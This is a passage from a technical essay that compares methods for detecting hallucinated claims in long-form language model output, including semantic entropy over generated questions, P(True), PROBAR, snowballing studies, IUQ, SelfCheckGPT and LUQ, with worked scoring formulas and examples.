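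Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy while more than 80% of the claims remained, but P(True) was slightly more accurate once 20% had been removed. With 120 claims left, each claim changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so one or two claims could account for that narrow lead. The results therefore support semantic entropy more strongly for removing only the most suspicious claims than for discarding a fifth of them.

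### How fair the comparison was

Self-check was at a disadvantage in this test because it gave each claim a single yes or no, so all the claims that the model accepted tied. With only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of correct claims that the model accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects. If it accepted 90% of the correct claims and rejected 40% of the false ones, the AUROC would be 0.65. Asking the same question ten times and using the share of "yes" replies as the score could have given a finer ranking, with about half the calls that semantic entropy needs.

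P(True) was a fairer comparison because it also used generated questions and new answers. The main difference is that semantic entropy measures how much the answers and the claim disagree, while P(True) relies on the model's own judgement. But the P(True) prompt for biographies contained no solved examples. The prompt for short answers had included up to 20 questions with the correct verdicts, which improved the method's performance.

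Farquhar and colleagues find self-check's weak result interesting because the method should do very well if models can judge their own reliability well. Their explanation is that a model's answers can carry information about its uncertainty that asking the model cannot reveal. The biography test is consistent with this, but a cruder scoring scale could also explain part of the gap.

The test also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from grouping answers by meaning. The researchers could not compute their usual entropy over word strings for GPT-4, because that measure needs token probabilities. They could have counted distinct strings among the short answers instead, and even this crude count might have done fairly well, since many of the answers are single names or places.

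### What one small dataset can establish

With only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, the AUROC estimates are not very precise. An AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 and a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 0.84. The true uncertainty is probably larger because claims from the same biography are not independent. If GPT-4 confused one person with someone else, several claims in that person's biography would be wrong.

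All the claims also come from one 2023 model writing one kind of text, biographies. Biographies suit the procedure because many of their claims can be turned into questions whose answer is a name, date or place. Claims about why a treaty failed or how a drug works are harder to turn into questions with one-word answers.

The biggest gap is that the main text reports no AUROC for plain sentence resampling, the approach that the questions are supposed to improve on. Both alternatives in the test ask the model to judge its own claims instead of resampling sentences. The results therefore support questioning over those two methods, but the case against sentence resampling rests on the researchers' observation that new sentences often changed the subject and on the reasoning about structural variation.

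That reasoning is strong, and later work is consistent with it. Bouchard and colleagues cite studies in which methods designed for short answers generalise poorly to long outputs. But we can't tell from this how much the questions themselves improve detection. To find out, researchers would need to score the same claims with both methods, using a similar number of samples.

A rerun on FactualBio gives a less favourable picture of the original procedure. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, revised semantic entropy for long texts so that a model could reject doubtful sentences as it wrote. Their results with Qwen3-32B, as summarised on the website Papernotes, include the following AUROC values:

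| Method | AUROC on FactualBio with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| Self-check | 0.576 |
| Unrevised semantic entropy | 0.662 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Revised semantic entropy | 0.729 |

The unrevised version appears to be the 2024 procedure. It still beats self-check, but P(True) now scores higher. In their tests on short answers, Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and they suggested that it might become more competitive with very capable models. But the differences in the table are small for a dataset of this size, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

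If the rerun used the published biographies, GPT-4 wrote the claims and Qwen answered the questions. Disagreement could then mean that the two models had learned different things, even if neither was unsure. The score would then no longer measure GPT-4's uncertainty, although it could still help find false claims.

Li and colleagues kept the plan of asking several questions and averaging the entropies, but made three changes. They record which person or thing each claim is about, ask for questions with unambiguous answers, and tell the model to list every valid answer instead of picking one. These changes address cases in which the answers to a question differ even though the model is not uncertain about the fact.

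## When the question brings the unwanted variation back

A model can give different answers to a question that has several correct ones, even if it is certain of all of them. Farquhar and colleagues name question writing as the main source of errors in their five-step procedure, but say little about why, beyond noting that the questions aren't always well targeted. Later work explains these errors more precisely.

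### Two conditions for a sound question

Disagreement among answers measures factual uncertainty only if the question has exactly one correct answer and doesn't reveal it. If the question has several correct answers, the model can give different answers that are all true. If the question reveals the answer, the model can give the same answer every time even when it is uncertain about the fact.

*ComparisonQA* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions for testing models' knowledge, has nearly the same standards. Each question must have only one correct answer, and nobody should be able to guess it from the wording. For example, the standards rule out asking where the Sydney O-Class Tram mainly ran, because its name contains the answer.

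You can check fairly easily whether a question reveals the answer by comparing it with the claim. Checking whether it has only one correct answer is harder because that depends on facts about the world. For "What was Lindqvist's profession?", the model writing the question needs information about whether she had a second profession. If the same model wrote the biography, it may lack that information. A question about someone's year of birth always has one correct answer, but questions about jobs, homes, awards or children can have several.

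### The Katherine Ryan example

For some claims, no natural question meets both conditions. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer.

| Question | Only one correct answer? | Hides the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What was Katherine Ryan's profession? | No, she has several | Yes |
| Who worked as an actor? | No, thousands of people did | Yes |
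| What was Katherine Ryan's relation to the profession of acting? | Yes | No |
| Was Katherine Ryan an actor? | Yes | No |

The claim links one person to one profession, so there is little to ask about. If a question leaves out the profession, any job she has had could answer it, and if it leaves out the person, any actor could. A question that includes both can only be a yes-or-no question about whether she is an actor.

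The fuller sentence "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" avoids the problem because it answers "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" That question has one correct answer, the complete list, and doesn't reveal any of the professions.

### The choice of aspect returns

Asking about Lindqvist's profession removed structural variation because she had only one, so different answers contradicted each other about the same fact. Ryan's five professions are separate facts. If a model names only one, which one it names can vary between samples, so the question brings structural variation back.

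Suppose a model knows all five and is equally likely to name each. Its answers have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, none of which is factual uncertainty. With three sampled answers plus the original claim, its expected score would be about 1.00 in natural-logarithm units, compared with about 0.92 for Model B, which was guessing Lindqvist's profession. So the model that knows the facts would look slightly less reliable than the one guessing.

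The answers can also agree with each other but not with the claim. If the model answered "comedian" every time, the three answers would form one group and the claim about acting another, for a score of 0.562. Bouchard and colleagues compare the answers only with each other, so they would count three answers of "comedian" as perfect agreement. The claim about acting would pass without being checked against the answers, and so would a false claim that Ryan was an engineer if it led to the same question.

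The first kind of mistake may become more common as models improve. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes how many correct answers a question has from how many of them a particular model gives, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to give more.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much multiple correct answers weaken uncertainty scores, using matched versions of 539 questions. Each question had one version with a single correct answer and another with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, were about equally accurate on both versions.

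The study used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with a single correct answer and 0.429 on questions with several. The average also fell for the other 15 scores tested. But for two of the models, some of the 16 scores did slightly better when several answers were correct: 4 for one model and 7 for the other.

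The explanation is the same as for Ryan's professions. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, each gets 1/N, and the uncertainty is log N no matter how well the model knows them.

A third version of each question left out a key detail, so that nobody could tell what it referred to. The models hardly ever asked for clarification. They typically settled on one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. This caused the opposite error, in which their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

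Splitting text into claims can create such questions by removing context. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand and found that 13 could not be understood without the surrounding text. For example, a claim that "the show won an award" could lead to the question "Which award did the show win?" Without context identifying the show, the model could give consistent answers about the wrong one.

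### How finely to split claims

Bouchard and colleagues' prompt for splitting text includes an example that turns one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. The claim about his date of birth makes a good question. "Michael Collins was a test pilot" has the same problem as the claim about Ryan, because he was also an astronaut. "Michael Collins is retired" is hard to turn into anything except a yes-no question. When the researchers inspected their data, they found many atomic claims poorly suited to this method.

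They note that Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and got better results. The biographies in FactualBio have one claim for every 62 characters, or roughly ten words, while those in the later study have one for about every four words.

But larger claims make errors harder to locate, since one score for the whole list of Ryan's professions would not show which item was wrong. Asking for a list also brings back variation in which items the model mentions. One answer might be "comedian, writer and presenter" and another "comedian, actress and singer", and these would form separate groups even though both are true. Asking for all her professions works well only if the model gives the complete list each time.

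This suggests splitting a sentence only into pieces that can each be the answer to a question with one correct answer. A birth year and a birthplace can be separate claims, but a list of professions should stay together, at least while the model writes the question. We could then use the answers to score each profession separately, for example by counting how many of the lists include acting.

Some evidence favors asking about larger claims. Bouchard and colleagues found that questions about whole sentences gave a higher AUROC than questions about atomic claims in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although errors are generally harder to detect in sentences. But they asked two questions per sentence and only one per claim, so size may not explain the whole difference. They suggest that claims of intermediate size might be a better compromise, but didn't test them.

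### Adequate answers with different meanings

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) challenges the assumption that variation in meaning is a sign of error. Its example is the question "What is a date?" One model might correctly describe a fruit, a day on the calendar and a romantic meeting, while another might give three different nonsensical answers, and semantic entropy would be at its maximum for both.

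They propose judging each answer separately instead of comparing the answers with each other. An answer is adequate if it is a reasonable response to any plausible interpretation of the question. Their measure, PROBAR (the probability of adequate responses), is estimated from N samples:

PROBAR ≈ (number of adequate samples) / N

The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model.

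Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on four OPT models, an older family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten samples per prompt in three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and predicting the next word of a text. In one passage, a character's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?"

PROBAR generally had a higher AUROC than entropy over strings, semantic entropy and a version of P(True). The main exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on general-knowledge questions, where PROBAR had no advantage. Most of the variation on those questions came from paraphrases, which semantic entropy is designed to handle.

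The researchers also grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous passage questions by hand. Even with these groups, semantic entropy did worse than PROBAR using an automatic judge. This suggests that better grouping alone would not fix semantic entropy on such questions.

However, PROBAR also has an advantage unrelated to ambiguity, because its judge can use extra information. The judge could check answers to the passage questions against the passage, and for general-knowledge questions it was a newer Mistral model that relied on its own training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a better-informed model mark the answers. PROBAR also did better on passage questions that weren't ambiguous, which Ilia and Aziz attribute to its ability to catch confident errors. That ability is useful, but it means PROBAR partly checks facts rather than only measuring the original model's uncertainty.

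It also needs a separate judge for each new kind of task. The researchers did not directly evaluate the judge for general knowledge, and they tested only short answers.

PROBAR would need changes before it could score claims. If a biography falsely said that Ryan was an engineer, the model might still answer "comedian", "writer" and "presenter" when asked for her profession. All three answers are adequate, so PROBAR would be 1 even though the claim is false. The judge would have to assess the claim as well as the answers.

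### A year or a full date

Answers can also agree on a fact but give different amounts of detail, as in the television example, where semantic entropy treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Entropy over word strings avoided that mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that the exact day probably doesn't matter in this context.

A question beginning with "when" doesn't specify how detailed the answer should be, so the model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to its certainty. Suppose the date is 1998 in the claim and in one answer, but 1 October 1998 in two other answers. A strict two-way test would split these four items into two equal groups, giving a score of 0.693. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would give 0.

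The looser rule doesn't help when neither answer entails the other. For instance, "in Leipzig" and "at a university" could both correctly answer "Where did Lindqvist work?" Asking a narrower question, such as "In which year?" or "In which city?", is often simpler.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking several questions about each claim helps most when the claim has several parts. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) asks up to three because extracted claims are not always atomic. Its example, "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", contains both a year and a place. But six questions about whether Ryan was an actor could easily share the same flaw. If one flawed question scored 1.00 and five good ones scored 0, the average would be only 0.17, but it would be 1.00 if all six were flawed in the same way.

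Extra questions alone don't seem to be enough. In Fan and colleagues' tests on biographies, the entropy of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.833 for claim-response entailment, which checks how many resampled passages support the claim. But their entropy score also counted variation in wording, and they did not compare it with a version that asked only one question, so it is unclear how much the additional questions helped.

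Instructions to answer briefly also have a drawback. If a question has several correct answers, a model told to give only one name or thing has to choose among them. Li and colleagues avoid this by instructing the model to list every valid answer, though the lists may be incomplete in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues do not report in their main article how their method performs without the instruction to answer briefly.

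Another option is to count only contradictions, so that "comedian" and "writer" don't count against each other. Bouchard and colleagues tried five ways to compare answers to questions about atomic claims, and counting contradictions did best in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, but its AUROC was at most about 0.04 higher than semantic entropy's. Counting contradictions between answers also can't help when the model gives the same answer every time and that answer has nothing to do with the claim. Fan and colleagues address this by checking whether the answers contradict the claim itself.

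The most direct remedy is to test whether a question has only one correct answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding an estimate of a question's ambiguity made errors easier to predict across models, datasets and uncertainty measures. The estimates often worked as well as the true ambiguity labels or better, which is encouraging because a system checking new text would not have those labels. But the study used question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA, not questions generated from claims.

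The difference between 0.429 and 0.589 in *Why Don't You Know?* is a rough and probably optimistic estimate of how much single-answer questions might help. GPT-5 rewrote each question to fit an answer already known to be correct, and people then checked the results with web searches and rejected questions that were difficult to convert. An automatic system for checking claims would have neither the known answer nor the human review. Narrowing a question can also reveal its answer. "Which faction in the English Civil War fought for Parliament?" has one correct answer, the Parliamentarians, but the question almost states it.

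Existing automatic checks don't cover both conditions. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to write questions for checking claims against documents. Another model judges the questions on criteria including whether the evidence can answer each one and whether it covers only one part of the claim. Yes-no questions are allowed, which makes sense when the answers come from documents rather than a model's memory. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" would probably pass, because it has a single focus and asks for a specific fact. To catch it, the checklist would also need to include whether a different answer could be true.

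## Whether the model should see its earlier text when questioned

Structural variation can make a model look less certain than it is. The text the model has already written can make it look more certain, because each new sentence has to fit what came before. If a biography has already called someone an architect, ten new versions of the next sentence may all describe buildings, even if the model only guessed the profession and got it wrong.

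Anyone who questions a model about its claims has to decide whether to show it its earlier passage. Farquhar and colleagues show it the text before the claim, while other methods leave the passage out.

### How earlier text hides uncertainty

Model B, from the earlier example, gave Marta Lindqvist one of four professions with equal probability. Suppose it then always adds that she studied the matching subject, so one of its biographies reads "Lindqvist worked as a botanist. She had studied botany." Its answers to "What subject did Lindqvist study?" depend on whether it sees the first sentence. If it does, it answers "botany" every time, and the entropy is 0 bits. If it sees only the question, its answers should divide evenly among four subjects, and the entropy is 2 bits.

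Information theory has an identity for this. Let X be the earlier text and V the value of the fact in question:

H(V) = H(V given X) + I(V; X)

The last term, the mutual information, is how much seeing X reduces the uncertainty about V on average. In the example, 2 = 0 + 2. A method that keeps the earlier text measures only H(V given X), so it misses any uncertainty the claim shares with earlier ones. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence between steps as hard to model explicitly, and they train a separate model to estimate it from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens.

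Nothing comes before the first guess in the passage, "Lindqvist worked as a botanist", so the model's answers about her profession vary whether or not it sees the earlier text. We should therefore expect a method that shows the model its earlier text to flag the first fabrication but miss later ones that follow from it.

Resampling the whole passage helps if the first guess varies between samples. Only about a quarter of model B's biographies would mention botany, so both claims would get little support. But if most samples start from the same false premise, they will also support each other's false details.

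### The snowballing experiments

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model can support a wrong answer with false claims that it labels false when asked about them separately. They called this hallucination snowballing.

They wrote three sets of 500 yes-no questions and put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each set had the same correct answer throughout, so a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it, such as a factor of a prime number. The researchers extracted that claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. These are GPT-4's results:

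| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a supporting claim GPT-4 later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number (a prime between 1,000 and 20,000) prime? | Yes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Can you get from one city to another on the 12 flights listed? | No | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | | 83.4% | 87.0% |

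ChatGPT was wrong less often, on 60.1% of the questions, and later rejected the supporting claim in 67.4% of those cases.

For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the models giving an answer first and then an explanation that has to support it. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, although the problems take several steps to solve.

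The prime-number test may exaggerate how well the models could detect their errors. None of the factors they proposed could be right, so a model that answered "no" to every follow-up question would have scored 100%. All three sets also consist of puzzles that require search or calculation, whereas writing a biography mostly requires recall. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, but they did not test it.

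Raising the sampling temperature to 0.9 made little difference, and GPT-4 was still wrong 81.7% of the time. At that error rate, two independent answers to the same question would both be wrong at least 67% of the time, and two wrong answers to a yes-no question always agree.

Telling the models to think step by step helped far more, cutting the error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Models that reason before they answer would probably avoid most of these mistakes, so the original error rates are now mainly of historical interest. But GPT-4 still made 58 errors with this prompt, and 55 of them involved a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

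### Errors that follow errors in long answers

More recently, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The largest model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one, which implies a rate of about 50% after an unsupported one.

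Semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on those that began a run. In the largest model, it averaged 0.255 on the first fabrication and 0.167 on later ones. Across the four models, later fabrications were nearly four times as common as first ones. We would expect this drop in entropy if earlier text hides uncertainty, but we can't tell from it how many errors a detector would miss, because that also depends on the entropy of true claims.

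Errors could also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti used only responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which only partly removes differences between easy and hard topics. A further experiment used a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the word choices between two claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. The text between the claims therefore seems to affect whether the second is fabricated, although the adjustment may also have introduced some of the stronger model's knowledge.

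### Asking who wrote an invented reference

Questions in a new session can get around this problem. An early test used references to books and articles, which language models often invent, because a web search can usually show whether a title exists. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts each checked 100 of these labels, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles.

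The researchers then compared two ways of questioning the model about a title. One was a direct query, which asks whether the work exists. They tried three wordings, sampled ten replies to each, and used the share of "yes" replies as the score.

An indirect query asks who wrote the work. The model answers three times in separate sessions, so no answer can influence the next. The same model then estimates how much each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0 to 100%. The score is the average overlap. If two answers name the same authors and the third names entirely different ones, the overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the score is 33%.

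The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open-ended descriptions. A model can easily output "yes" ten times when asked about a plausible title, but it is less likely to invent the same authors three times unless something in the title points to them.

Indirect queries had a higher AUROC than any direct query for ChatGPT and for Llama 2 70B, the largest of the three Llama models tested. For GPT-4, the indirect query reached 0.878 and the best direct query 0.887, a gap too small to mean much with 1,000 titles. One of the direct queries worked better than the indirect one for the two smaller Llama models, but no method worked well on them. Averaging the two kinds of query gave the best result for every model, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

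Sometimes the title itself suggested an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three answers named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite mistake, doubting a real reference, can occur when a model reproduces the title but not the authors. Agrawal and colleagues consider this less serious because it usually does less harm than trusting an invented reference.

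References are easier to use with this method than most claims in a biography, which need more preparation. A title normally identifies the work without surrounding text, and "Who wrote it?" has one correct answer if the work exists.

### Questioning a biography without the passage

Fan and colleagues apply the same idea to whole passages in a method called Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification. The model writes five responses to a prompt and splits each one into claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and gives three one-sentence answers to each. When it answers, it sees the topic prompt but not the passage.

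The model next estimates what percentage of the answers' content contradicts the passage so far, including the claim itself. If X(q, i) is that estimate, as a fraction, for question q about claim i, and n is the number of questions, the claim's faithfulness is

F(i) = 1 − (1/n) Σ X(q, i)

where the sum runs over the n questions. A score of 1 means that the answers never contradict the passage, and 0 means that they contradict it completely.

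The main example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography that described him as an Irish architect and included an invented firm, tower and two awards. All eleven claims in it were false. Yet three of the five responses called Byrne an Irish architect, so comparing passages gave that claim a support score of 0.60.

When asked for Byrne's profession without the passage, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a faithfulness of 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. The questions revealed uncertainty that the matching biographies didn't show. But the 0.5 rating is odd, because "architect" doesn't contradict "Irish architect". A rating of 0 would have given a faithfulness of 0.33, so the error made the method look better here than it should.

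Hiding the passage also didn't remove every trace of the mistake. All three of the model's answers about Byrne's awards named medals for architecture. None matched the award in the passage, but a person can win several awards, so the model rated the contradictions low and the false claim got a faithfulness score of 0.72. Only one of the five biographies supported the claim, so comparing passages was more useful in this case.

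Averaged over 50 biographies, faithfulness ranged from 0.927 for GPT-4o to 0.679 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. It was higher on LongFact, which mostly covers better-known subjects, at 0.974 for GPT-4o and 0.911 for Mistral. These scores aren't strictly comparable because each model judged its own contradictions, so a model that is bad at noticing them would look more faithful.

A high score doesn't mean the claims are true, either. The short answer "civil engineer" was also wrong, although Fan and colleagues treat such answers as the model's real knowledge. A contradiction shows that the model responds differently to two prompts, but not which response is right.

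### How faithfulness enters the final score

The final score combines faithfulness with support from the other passages. Fan and colleagues first calculate a weight for each claim, which also includes the unfaithfulness of earlier claims:

W(i) = Σ (1 − F(j)) e^(−λ(i − j))

The sum runs over every claim j from the first to the current one, and λ sets how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. A false statement near the start therefore casts doubt on what follows. The article then gives the uncertainty as

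U(i) = S(i) × W(i)

where S(i) is the share of sampled passages that entail the claim.

This formula looks backwards. As printed, more support means more uncertainty, so a claim found in all five passages would score five times as high as one found in a single passage with the same weight. But in discussing Byrne, the researchers treat support as a sign of confidence, which low faithfulness should reduce. These two uses of support conflict, and it is unclear from the article how the final score combines support and faithfulness.

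Earlier claims may also matter less than the method assumes. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers with the later claims in the passage instead of the earlier ones. Detection got worse in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and they conclude that models fabricate facts to fit what they have already written. But the reversed version also leaves out the claim being checked, which the usual version includes, and that alone could explain the difference. In another test, letting doubt carry over from earlier claims raised the average AUROC on biographies only from 0.849 to 0.856.

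### Recall and writing are different tasks

Answers given without the passage show how a model responds to a short question, which may differ from how it states the same fact in a biography. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured this difference in 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia and wrote five factual questions about each. The models answered each question separately and also answered one long query per topic that asked for all five facts.

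For nearly every model, the two answers about a fact were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time. If a model were right 40% of the time in each format and the results were unrelated, we would expect 52%. So the results are clearly related, but for about a quarter of the facts the model was right in only one format. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most likely next token. The two answers probably differed more often than this, since two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

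When only one answer was correct, it was usually the separate one. This favours hiding the passage, because the new answers can then expose a mistake the model made while writing, as long as the method compares them with the claim as well as with each other.

The reverse also happened, though less often, and a correct passage would then look suspect. Earlier text may help a model recall a fact as well as mislead it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy within a long answer rose to 57% after four correct facts in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Some of this difference must come from the topics, since half were popular Wikipedia pages and half were obscure ones, where a run of errors is more likely. Accuracy also fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, though harder later questions could explain part of that drop.

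### Choosing what the model sees

Keeping the earlier text lets the model understand claims that depend on it. For example, "She moved there in 1895" makes no sense without the text that identifies "she" and "there". Keeping the text also means the model is questioned under conditions close to those in which it wrote the claim, so the score describes the uncertainty at that point in the passage. However, earlier errors also remain in view and influence the answers.

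If the model can't see its earlier text, the question has to identify its subject. "When did Marta Lindqvist move to Leipzig?" may be enough, unless several people have that name. Adding a description, as in "the botanist Marta Lindqvist", would repeat the earlier text's claim about her profession, which may be false. The safest details to add are those in the user's original request, because the model didn't invent them.

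Hiding the passage seems the better default for finding fabrications whenever a question can identify its subject in this way. If a claim only makes sense in context, the method could keep the few words needed to understand it and remove the rest.

Asking each question both with and without the earlier text takes more model calls, but it can show where an error may have started. If the answers agree with the text visible but vary without it, the claim probably depends on an earlier claim in the passage, which is the one to check first. The answers could also vary because the question no longer makes clear whom it is about, so the wording needs checking too. Fan and colleagues did not ask their questions with the passage visible, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from hiding it.

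## Methods that separate facts from wording without asking questions

Asking questions keeps the subject fixed, but a badly chosen question can bring back the unwanted variation. Two other families of methods don't use questions. The first still resamples whole passages, but checks whether each passage supports a particular claim rather than whether two passages mean the same thing. The second uses only the original response and the probabilities of the other words the model could have written.

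### Checking a claim against whole passages

Two biographies that select different facts almost never entail each other, but both may entail the claim "Lindqvist worked as a botanist." If we test only whether each passage entails that claim, the passage's other facts, their order and their wording no longer matter. But structural variation can still affect the result, because some passages may not mention her profession at all.

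*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) took one response from GPT-3 and sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt. It compared each sentence of the response with each passage and averaged the results, so a sentence scored near 0 if the passages agreed with it and near 1 if they didn't.

They tried five ways of making the comparison. One uses an entailment model, which gives a raw score to each of its three labels. If z_e is the score for entailment and z_c the score for contradiction, then

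P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The score for the neutral label doesn't appear in this formula.

Another version prompts a language model to judge whether the passage supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The remaining versions find the most similar sentence in each passage, use multiple-choice questions, or count how often the sentence's words occur in the passages. The multiple-choice version also relies on questions, but a separate system answers them from the sampled passages, which can still omit the fact.

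For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages about subjects from WikiBio, and annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences fully accurate. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged as the method flags more sentences. Random flagging would score 73.0 out of 100. Asking a language model scored 93.4, and the entailment model scored 92.5.

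The entailment model also needs much less computation than a language model. A typical passage has eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 samples takes 160 calls to a language model. With only four samples, though, the correlation between passage scores and human judgements fell only slightly, from 0.783 to 0.765.

As Manakul and colleagues acknowledge, a sentence can mix true and false statements, but it gets only one score.

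### LUQ and its variants

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, used the same kind of comparison to measure uncertainty about a whole prompt. In LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, every sampled response takes a turn as the one under test. The method compares each of its sentences with every other response and computes

P(entail) = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

It averages this value over the sentences and the other responses to get a confidence for each response. The uncertainty for the prompt is one minus the average confidence.

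Zhang and colleagues say they chose entailment over contradiction because a response can avoid contradicting a sentence by being irrelevant. This is a good reason, but their formula leaves out the neutral label, so P(entail) is exactly 1 − P(contradict) and the choice only reverses the direction of the score. The formula would have to include the neutral label to count irrelevant responses as a sign of doubt.

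Two variants of LUQ make the comparison finer. LUQ-Atomic first splits the response into atomic claims to handle sentences that are only partly true. LUQ-Pair keeps whole sentences but compares each one with the individual sentences of the other response and takes the highest entailment score, because entailment models can perform poorly on long inputs. Both variants consistently did better than the original LUQ.

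The main test of LUQ used biographies generated by six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and scored with FActScore, which splits a text into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The correlation between LUQ's uncertainty and factuality ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini. For the three open models, it was between −0.72 and −0.78, compared with −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy over whole responses. So checking individual sentences helped, although semantic entropy correlated with factuality much more strongly here than on LongFact, where the correlation was near zero.

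The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT came close to LUQ. For Gemini, its correlation was −0.845, compared with −0.851 for LUQ. This isn't surprising, since both use the same ratio and differ mainly in which responses they check.

### What a silent passage counts for

Suppose we check one claim against ten sampled passages. Three entail it, six don't mention its subject and one contradicts it. Bouchard and colleagues compare three formulas for scoring such a claim. Each uses p_e and p_c, the entailment model's probabilities for entailment and contradiction, and averages the result over the passages:

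- entailment: p_e
- non-contradiction: 1 − p_c
- the ratio used in LUQ: p_e / (p_e + p_c)

If the entailment model were perfect and always certain, the entailment score would be 3/10 = 0.3 and the non-contradiction score would be 9/10 = 0.9. The scores differ only because the six passages that neither entail nor contradict the claim count against it in the first formula and for it in the second.

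The ratio has no natural value for a passage that doesn't address the claim. A perfect model would give p_e and p_c of zero, which makes the ratio undefined, but a real model gives two small numbers. If they are 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, the ratio is 0.67 and the claim's average over all ten passages is 0.70. If they are 0.01 and 0.03, the ratio is 0.25 and the average is 0.45. The claim's score changes by 0.25 even though the model gives the neutral label a probability of at least 96% in both cases. Neutral passages therefore still count fully in the average when the neutral label is left out, and their ratios depend on a distinction between entailment and contradiction that there is little reason to expect the model to make accurately.

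We can separate the effect of silence from the effect of factual disagreement. Let a be the share of passages that mention the claim's subject, and v the share of those that agree with the claim. Then

entailment = a × v

non-contradiction = 1 − a × (1 − v)

In the example, a is 0.4 and v is 0.75. Only v measures factual uncertainty, while a measures structural variation. Both formulas mix the two, so when the model rarely mentions a subject, entailment approaches 0 and non-contradiction approaches 1, whatever the value of v.

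We could estimate v directly by adding up the probabilities before dividing, as Σ p_e / (Σ p_e + Σ p_c). This gives 0.75 with a perfect model, and silent passages with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 change it only to 0.746. The three formulas instead average over passages last. The drawback of adding first is that the estimate may depend on very few passages. If only one passage mentions the subject and it happens to agree, the estimate is 1.

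The table shows how the two simpler formulas treat four invented claims, each checked against ten passages.

| Claim | Entail | Silent | Contradict | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and in every passage | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True, but seldom mentioned | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A guess about something every passage covers | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
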